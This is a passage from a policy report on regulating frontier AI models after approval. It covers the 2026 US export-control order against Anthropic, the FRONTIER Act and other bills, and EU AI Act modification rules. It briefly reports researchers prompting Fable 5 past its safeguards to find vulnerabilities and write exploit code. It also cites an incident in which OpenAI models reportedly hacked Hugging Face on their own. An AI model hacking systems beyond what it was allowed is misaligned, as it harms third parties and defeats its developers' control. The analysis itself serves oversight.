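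The burden of proof also did not speed up the Makena case. The drug stayed on sale throughout, so its owner gained from delay despite having the weaker evidence. Patients who took Makena during those years faced risks, including blood clots, with no proven benefit.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic. On June 9, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

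At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

Legion LegalTech, an American startup that used Fable 5, sued the government on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

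On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for named organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the controls until June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted them for both models.

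Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction over GPT-5.6. The White House asked the company to limit access before it released the model, the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them.

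The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then did more testing. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### How fast and how precise the order was

The government got Fable 5 out of use three days after its release. Speed matters with a hosted model because attackers can immediately use a new way around the safeguards. The government also had serious reasons for concern. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such abilities. They also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, which was a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor.

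Anthropic replied that Amazon's finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its evidence at the time. But if Anthropic was right, shutting off Fable 5 denied attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

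The order was also too broad. Officials were concerned about foreign agencies and a weak filter, but Anthropic had to cut off every American customer as well, including organizations that used Mythos 5 to defend infrastructure. An order to fix the filter within days, and to send all security questions to Opus 4.8 until it was fixed, would have dealt with the reported weakness and left the rest of Fable 5 in use.

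The GPT-5.6 preview caused less disruption because no customer lost a service it already relied on. It still kept the model from many people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

### Published criteria, future models and legal authority

The Commerce Department's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company could not tell from it what fix would satisfy the government.

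Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not need the interagency review that license applications get (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for everyone.

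No published standard defined how serious a weakness had to be before the government would act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each way around a model's safeguards would get a score on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and
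- how easily others could find it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. A regulator could use a similar scale and publish in advance which scores would lead to a suspension. The regulator should do the scoring itself, since a developer will be tempted to rate its own faults as minor.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In the earlier letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the list of permitted organizations "at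 any time".

Conditions on a company's future models may be justified, because its next model could have the same weakness. But they should apply to every frontier developer and describe specific duties. A promise to cooperate on unwritten protocols is hard to keep or enforce, because nobody can tell exactly what would break it.

The legal authority for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two grounds. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that could end up with military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, but that rule is tied to particular countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

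The department also treated remote access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if they did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests its sponsors thought the department needed new authority.

No court settled the question. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. In August, in a separate dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk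 and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). She did not rule on the export controls.

An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court reviews it, so an AI law should provide for a hearing within days. The Center for American Progress suggests Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

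### Choosing a remedy

An AI statute could give the regulator several remedies.

| Remedy | When it would suit Tern 2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Larkfield can repair a faulty filter within days | Misuse can continue during the repair |
| Narrower access | A new tool is safe only with verified users | Honest users lose access, and verification can fail |
| Suspension | Attackers have a serious way around the filters and Larkfield has no quick fix | Customers lose a service suddenly, perhaps over a false alarm |
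| Revocation | Larkfield hid test results, or cannot make the model safe | Larkfield can delay it by contesting the case |
| Automatic expiry | Larkfield cannot show that the model still meets the permit's conditions | The regulator may renew permits without checking |

The regulator should usually seek correction before withdrawing an approval. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes a license. The act makes exceptions for willful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also refers to a separate power to suspend a drug's approval when the drug is an "imminent hazard".

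A regulator can reasonably suspend a model on weaker evidence than it would need for revocation, because it can reverse a suspension. Suppose a fault would cause harm worth H a day if it is real, and a suspension would cost customers C a day. If p is the probability that the fault is real, suspension is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

If H is $50 million and C is $2 million, the regulator should suspend the model when the probability exceeds 4 percent. Nobody can estimate the harm from hacking this precisely, but officials clearly do not need to wait until they are sure. They can reduce the cost of a false alarm by letting Larkfield move its customers to an older approved model during the suspension.

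A temporary suspension could still become permanent in effect without the regulator ever justifying a revocation. The law should therefore end a suspension after perhaps 14 days unless the regulator publishes its reasons and persuades a judge to extend it. The regulator could leave out details of any weakness that would help an attacker.

### How expiry moves the burden of proof

An approval with no end date stays in force until the regulator builds a case against it and wins. If the approval expires, the holder has to make the case for renewal, so missing evidence counts against the holder. If Makena's approval had been set to expire one year after the trial results unless the company proved a benefit, it would have ended in March 2020, about three years before the FDA withdrew it.

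Larkfield's permit expires on December 31, 2027. The regulator could require a renewal application by October 1, with a list of all changes and copies, the latest usage totals, and new test results from an assigned evaluator. If the results could not rule out a dangerous gain in hacking ability, the regulator would let the permit expire, even without proof that Tern 2 was dangerous.

Expiry dates work only if the regulator is willing to refuse renewal. Some regulators renew approvals almost automatically, and officials will find it hard to refuse when millions of people depend on a model. Staggering the dates would help, because officials would not have to review every developer's application in the same month.

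A slow regulator could also shut down a safe model by failing to decide in time. The Administrative Procedure Act prevents this for license holders who apply on time to renew a license for a continuing activity, generally keeping the old license in force until the agency decides. But this protection again lets the holder benefit from delay, because Tern 2 could keep running for years while officials reviewed its application.

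Congress could limit the extension for AI permits to 60 days and fund enough staff to finish most reviews within that time. If the regulator still had not decided, Larkfield could ask a court to order a decision. Until the regulator decided, Larkfield could keep serving existing customers but could not add tools or accept new level 2 organizations.

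## What US bills and licensing proposals say about changes after approval

Most US proposals would make developers register, publish reports, submit to tests or give officials early access, but would leave the decision to release a model with the developer. Under such a law, Larkfield would have no permit to lose at a renewal date. The law could still control later changes, but it would have to set duties that apply when a change occurs, because the developer would have no approved scope to exceed.

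### Which proposals include a real approval

Of the bills pending in Congress, the MONITOR Act looks most like a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as requiring approval before release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to join a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. Developers who didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require models to pass the tests. Its effect on later changes depends on whether an update counts as a new deployment. A developer would have to return to the program even to fix a filter if every update counts, while one round of testing could cover years of changes if none does.

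Two proposals from outside government would create an approval system outright: Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* and a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy have outlined, would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. A liability rule doesn't require a list of changes that developers must report, but a court would still have to decide who pays when a customer's fine-tuning or a new owner's weaker filter contributed to the harm.

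The FRONTIER Act does not require approval either. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model, but under the July text officials could not refuse a registration because a model is dangerous. The bill has the most detailed rules on later changes of any in Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Trahan summarized an updated version in November, and that version may reword these rules.

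### What counts as a change in the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or one that includes a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its three examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature.

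This definition is partly circular. A developer must decide whether a change needs a risk assessment before it can tell whether it has to report the change. The bill doesn't list the changes that need an assessment, and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that sees no need to assess a change can therefore conclude that it has nothing to report.

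The examples limit this somewhat, because a developer that released its weights could hardly call the change insignificant. The bill requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria within 180 days of enactment. But the duty to publish reports has no delayed start, so developers would apply the definition on their own until the Under Secretary issued the criteria.

A bigger problem is that the definition concerns how a developer deploys a model, not what the model can do. Suppose Larkfield trains Tern 2 further on computer security problems and puts the new weights behind the same website. Larkfield has not obviously changed how it deploys the model, even if the model has become much better at hacking. It would clearly have to report only if the result counted as "new", and the bill does not define that word.

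It is also unclear whether relaxing a filter would count as a significant change. All three examples add something to the model or widen access to it, so removing a safeguard fits them less well, though a court might still count it. When a customer builds a better scaffold, the developer has not changed its deployment.

The Under Secretary's criteria could settle some of these cases. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and a court might not let the criteria turn a definition based on deployment into one based on capability. Congress would do better to list changes to weights, safeguards, tools and access in the definition itself, and to require an assessment of each change unless tests show that its effect is small.

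The bill uses "substantial modification" differently when it defines a frontier model. That definition adds up the computing power for the original training and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", so the term seems to mean more training here.

The addition itself is useful, because a model can cross the threshold of 10^26 FLOP after its release. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP at first and 3 × 10^25 later:

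8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The model would then become a frontier model, although neither round of training was large enough alone. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress can bring those models under the law.

### Declared uses and safety frameworks

The developer's report must include the model's "intended utilization" and any general restrictions on it. This information has much less legal effect than the list of approved uses on a drug label, because the bill does not forbid other uses or require a new report when customers find one.

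A developer breaks the law if it knowingly gives a false impression of the intended use. Suppose Larkfield describes Tern 2 as a tool for programmers, and a year later users have 6 million conversations a month with it about medicine doses. The description was true when Larkfield made it. Larkfield has no clear duty to publish anything about the new use unless it adds a medical feature or makes some other substantial modification.

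A company's safety framework is more binding, because large developers must comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. An outside auditor must check every year that they have done so. If Larkfield had promised in its framework to keep the cyber filter on for the general public, turning it off would break the law. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

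But Larkfield could change the framework first. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer make a "material modification" to its framework and publish a justification up to 30 days later. It applies the same rule whether the change weakens or strengthens a protection, while the nuclear and drug rules would treat those two cases very differently.

The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could prevent the worst changes. Beyond these requirements, developers have a reason to write vague promises, since an auditor will struggle to show that a company has broken one. A better rule would let developers strengthen a framework immediately but require them to give notice, perhaps 30 days, before weakening it.

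### Selling a model without consent

A large developer that sells a frontier model must renew its registration by the date of the transfer. It does not need the Under Secretary's consent and can transfer the weights on the day it files.

The filing would also contain little about the sale. The bill requires a registration to identify the developer, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, but not the buyer, the model or any copies the seller will keep. Under a literal reading, a developer could sell its best model and send the government the same details about itself as before. The Under Secretary prescribes the form and might ask for the missing information, but the bill should require it.

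The buyer might have no duties under the bill, which defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that only bought one would not have to register, publish a report or tell the government if someone stole the weights. If the buyer fine-tuned the model, it might become a frontier developer, because the computing total includes the original training. The text does not make clear whether the seller's computing counts toward the buyer's total.

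Under the FRONTIER Act, notice of a sale would be enough even if the seller gave up control and nobody took over its duties. The FCC, by contrast, accepts notice alone for a spectrum lease only if the license holder stays responsible.

Some deals might not require a filing. Only a "transfer of ownership" of a model triggers one, so a developer could sell another company a permanent right to run and alter a copy, and argue that the developer still owned the model.

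A developer must file again if its reported owners change, as they would if someone bought the whole company. Privately held developers must report anyone who owns at least 5 percent, but publicly traded ones must report only owners of at least 50 percent. An investor could therefore acquire 49 percent of a publicly traded developer, which is often enough to control a company, without appearing in the registration.

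The registration duty also covers only "large" developers, meaning those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue could therefore sell a frontier model without registering, even though the model might be as dangerous as any other developer's.

The bill sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration, or about $3.65 million a year. That is a minor expense for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A developer that fails to report stolen weights within 72 hours could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

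Releasing weights is one of the bill's examples of a substantial modification, so a sale might also require a public report on the model's risks. The report would tell outsiders more than the registration does, but the developer could publish it on the day of the sale, too late to stop the buyer from copying the weights.

### When an assessment goes out of date

The bill responds better to changes for the largest developers. Between the regular six-monthly reports, a licensed evaluator must also issue a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, whether because of new information, a material change to the model or new capabilities.

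A supplemental report comes close to reopening an approval. It can address an improvement from a customer's scaffold or from extra computing time, which the definition of substantial modification probably does not cover. The developer then has seven days to tell the evaluator what it will do, and the evaluator has another seven to judge whether the planned response is enough. The Under Secretary must receive the developer's response and the evaluator's opinion within 21 days of the supplemental report.

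But the evaluator first has to learn of the change. The July text requires developers to give evaluators access to records and systems on request, but it does not generally require them to report each update. An evaluator could therefore spend months studying a version that customers no longer use. Congress could fix this with little extra work by requiring developers to send evaluators their change records every week.

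Employees might fill the gap, but ARI criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill also does not plainly require a developer to carry out the evaluator's recommendations, and it is unclear what happens if the developer ignores them. The developer must describe the steps it has taken or plans to take, and can be fined for failing to respond. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this requirement appears among the rules for licensing evaluators and may apply only to them.

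If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If the danger is serious but less urgent, the government receives a critical report, but the bill does not expressly authorize it to restrict the model.

### Emergency orders that follow a model

The Secretary could issue an order suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. These orders carry the bill's strongest rules on modification and transfer. They would bind the developer's successors and anyone to whom the developer assigns its rights, so a developer could not escape an order by selling the company.

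The order also covers altered versions of the model unless it provides otherwise. If the Secretary suspended Tern 2, Larkfield could not put it back into service by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. Larkfield also could not use Tern 2's answers as a large part of the training material for a replacement. A digital fingerprint could not identify these derived models.

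The rule would have less effect on weights that a developer had already published. The order would bind an unrelated person who had downloaded them only if that person knew about it and acted together with the developer or another company it covers.

Few changes would justify an order, because a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a weakened filter helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate break-ins that cost $5 million each, the total damage would be $5 billion, but each incident would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

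The bill would fix several faults in the June order against Anthropic. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or ways of access, and would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent.

The bill does less to speed up court review. A provisional order can last 45 days, and courts may hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issues a final order. An order as short as the one in June would end before a court could consider most objections. The developer could ask for a Commerce Department hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the decision could take 30 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making new findings.

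Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The emergency section would also become the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not send another private letter on those grounds. They might still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign military agencies.

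### Early access and shutdown powers

Senator Mark Warner's two 2026 bills would give the government early access to models, for 21 days under one and 45 under the other. Voluntary access under the current executive order lasts up to 30 days. Early access gives officials time to find a weakness and warn the developer, but it does not by itself let them block the release.

One of the bills, S. 5061, covers models that "could be modified" to reach dangerous performance. Most of the other proposals don't deal with such modifications until after release. Officials applying Warner's test could ask before release about better scaffolds, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built.

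But someone with enough money could modify almost any model into something more dangerous, so the test needs a limit on effort, such as what a skilled team could do in a month with $1 million. Officials would still need to retest the model later.

Early access works best for major releases. If every update started a new waiting period, and each had to wait for the one before it, a developer could release at most eight updates a year under a 45-day rule or 17 under a 21-day rule, and either wait is too long for security fixes. But if updates never started a new waiting period, a developer could submit a modest model for early access and add its most dangerous abilities a month after release.

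Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill's bipartisan sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without OpenAI intending it. The power would apply however a model became dangerous, so nobody would have to prove that a change was substantial. But a shutdown is too drastic for the many changes that call only for a new test or a stricter filter.

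The shutdown bill could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act. Under that act, another law could authorize restrictions on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly referred to the act's emergency section. If Congress wanted both, it would have to link them with such a reference.

The Hugging Face incident may change the FRONTIER Act too. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules would be useful because the bill's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a developer could connect a model under test to the internet without making a reportable change.

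Plans in the Senate are less specific. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also held talks about legislation. A federal testing role would help control changes after approval only if the eventual bill specified when a developer had to resubmit a model for testing.

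### What AI companies propose

OpenAI has proposed that frontier models be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release.

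The deadline could become an even bigger weakness after release, because developers update models far more often than they launch new ones. If CAISI had to evaluate every update, it would miss more deadlines, and developers would release more updates before their evaluations were finished. If it evaluated only new models, developers could avoid evaluation by calling a major improvement an update.

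The Institute for Security and Technology also questions OpenAI's plan to build a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government assessment might be faster and more independent. This seems true of retests too, because an agency that had kept the approved version and its test results could quickly compare the new version with them.

Anthropic's June framework would give the government more power, including authority to block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would also require a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious security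 incidents within 15 days. False statements could bring civil penalties.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the regular risk reports as going beyond the system cards developers already publish. A system card describes a model at its release, while a risk report covers the company's overall position and can include later changes. Six months between reports is still a long time for a hosted model such as Fable 5, which Anthropic changed within two days of its release.

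A regulator therefore also needs triggers between reports. Under Anthropic's proposal, the trigger is apparently a model that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. That is a better test than the FRONTIER Act's "significant change in how such model is deployed", because it is tied directly to the danger. It would cover further training with no visible change to the website, as well as loosening a filter without changing the weights.

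"Materially" would still need a numerical limit, measured from the last version that officials fully examined.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier AI. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

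That waiting period limits how a company can change its own use of a model. A developer might start using its model for AI research without altering the weights, selling a copy or giving outsiders access. The FRONTIER Act would not treat this as a substantial modification, because its definition of deployment covers only access by third parties. It relies instead on large developers to send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so the model might already have helped to build its successor before the government receives a summary.

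Anthropic has voluntarily started a version of this rule. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This experiment can show whether evaluators find problems within 14 days, but a company under competitive pressure can drop a voluntary wait.

Embedded evaluators would help with all the other triggers. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see a relaxed filter or a new internal use within days, before the company decided whether to call the change material. The government would need to ensure that they could report what they saw without the company's permission, as with resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

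### How the research designs handle updates

Salvador's *Certified Safe* would require approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. It would apply only to the largest projects. The deployment approval fits change control well, because a developer could not call a new tool a minor change if the deployment card did not allow it.

The training approval would be less useful after release, because further training could be too small to require it. The deployment approval should apply to the updated model regardless of how much the additional training cost.

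The Center for AI Policy's model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest systems. It sorted AI systems by level of concern. A model's move to a higher level is an obvious trigger for stricter review. But a model already at the highest level can become more capable without changing level, so regulators would still have to compare its new versions with the one they had approved.

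Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They find that FDA-style approval fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some harms, many different actors develop and use each model, and risks can spread from one system or user to others.

Their first point is that if officials cannot define the product, they cannot reliably decide when a developer has replaced it. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so the FDA can usually tell whether a company is selling the same drug, but a hosted AI system can change every day.

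Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other forms of regulation and from better testing methods before relying on approval. Regulators could learn some of this from registration and incident reports. A few years of change records would show which updates made models more dangerous, and regulators could use them to set better limits. The FRONTIER Act could supply these records if its filings described models as well as companies.

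### Discretion, delay and the advantage of large companies

A regulator that can reopen an approval after any "significant" change has great power over a developer. It could threaten a review to win an unrelated concession, or excuse one company from a rule it enforces against another. Vague triggers for review make both abuses easier. Congress can reduce the danger with published limits, written reasons and quick access to the courts. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings for a final emergency order, but leaves too much of its definition of substantial modification to later rules.

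Officials may also know too little to write good triggers. Amodei refers to the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He also refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often understand a technology's effects only when it has become hard to control. He thinks these problems made AI legislation risky in 2023 and 2024, because it might have burdened companies without reducing the real dangers.

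This is a strong argument against fixing detailed technical rules in a statute, but a weaker one against change control, which lets officials correct an approval when they learn more. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. The Act should also provide for similar reviews of the triggers for reporting a change, and allow the computing threshold to go down as well as up.

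Delay is a more practical problem. OpenAI's deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also allows a change to go ahead when the agency hasn't finished reviewing it. The consequence of a missed deadline should depend on whether the developer can reverse the change. A hosted update could go ahead as long as the developer kept the old version ready. An open release, which nobody can reverse, should wait until the agency finishes its review.

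Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones. Suppose each report on a change costs $200,000 to prepare and a developer makes ten a year. The annual cost of $2 million would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 percent for a company with $20 million. Smaller developers might respond by making fewer improvements or selling themselves to a larger company.

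The FRONTIER Act reduces this burden by placing its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue and spending. Exempting smaller companies is reasonable for audits of a whole company, but it makes less sense for transfers, because a buyer can misuse a model just as easily if the seller was small. Every frontier developer should have to report a sale, and a short form listing the buyer and the number of copies would take little effort to complete.

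### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Approval before release? | Treatment of later changes | Power to punish or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No. Registration, reports and outside assessments | Reports on significant changes in deployment, a filing on transfer of ownership, and supplemental reports when assessments go out of date | Fines of $10,000 a day for registration failures and up to $1 million for most other violations. Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks |
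| Warner's two bills | No. Early access for 21 or 45 days | S. 5061 considers what a model could do after modification | Early access alone gives no power to refuse a release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Partly. Developers must take part in testing but need not pass | Depends on whether an update counts as a new deployment | At least $1 million a day |
| Homeland Security shutdown bill | No | Applies however a system became dangerous | Shutdown orders |
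| OpenAI's proposal | No. Mandatory evaluation, but release can follow a missed deadline | Depends on which updates need a new evaluation | The evaluator cannot block a release |
| Anthropic's June framework | Testing, with authority to block risky models | Risk reports at least every six months | Blocking power and civil penalties for false statements |
| Amodei's November principles | Testing and auditing, with power to block risky training | Embedded evaluators, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Government power to block training |
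| *Certified Safe* | Yes, for large-scale training and for deployment | Monitoring, with any deployment outside the listed conditions illegal | Refusal of approval |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Yes, for the riskiest systems | Stricter review for systems at higher levels of concern | Refusal of a permit |

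## What AI laws in force require when a model is modified

Congress has passed none of these bills, but the European Union and California already have rules that apply when a company changes a model. New York and Illinois will add theirs on January 1, 2027. Most of these rules require companies to publish reports, update documents, report incidents or hire auditors, but let them decide whether to release the model. The exception is part of the EU's AI Act, which will require some specialized systems to have a certificate from an outside body before anyone can sell them.

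The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as Tern 2. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published only one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

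| Law | Main kind of duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, and continuous risk assessment for the most capable models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Assessment before sale | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Assessment before sale | August 2, 2028 |
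| California's SB 53 | Published reports | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published reports and a filing with the state | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Published safety framework and outside audits | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Changes to high-risk systems in the EU

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions and marketing. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. For most listed purposes, the provider does the assessment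 itself.

A provider can't escape these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its own examples promote those uses, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an article in the legal newsletter datalawgy. The article discusses the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May.

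*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines changes to high-risk systems. It was written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in light rules. Under the Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, but under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change left unaffected.

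Under the Act, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment and the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change plans, except that the FDA reviews each plan. The provider of a hiring tool would usually assess its own, so providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

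One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether the same is true if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off score in the settings menu. Most people would call either change maintenance, though either could affect who gets an interview.

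### Who becomes responsible after a change

Under Article 25 of the Act, the retailer would take on the provider's duties because it made the substantial modification. A company also takes them on if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a company builds a tool that uses Tern 2 to rank job applicants by their résumés. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it, even though nobody has changed the model's weights or filters. American doctors who prescribe a drug for an unapproved use have no similar duty to assess that use.

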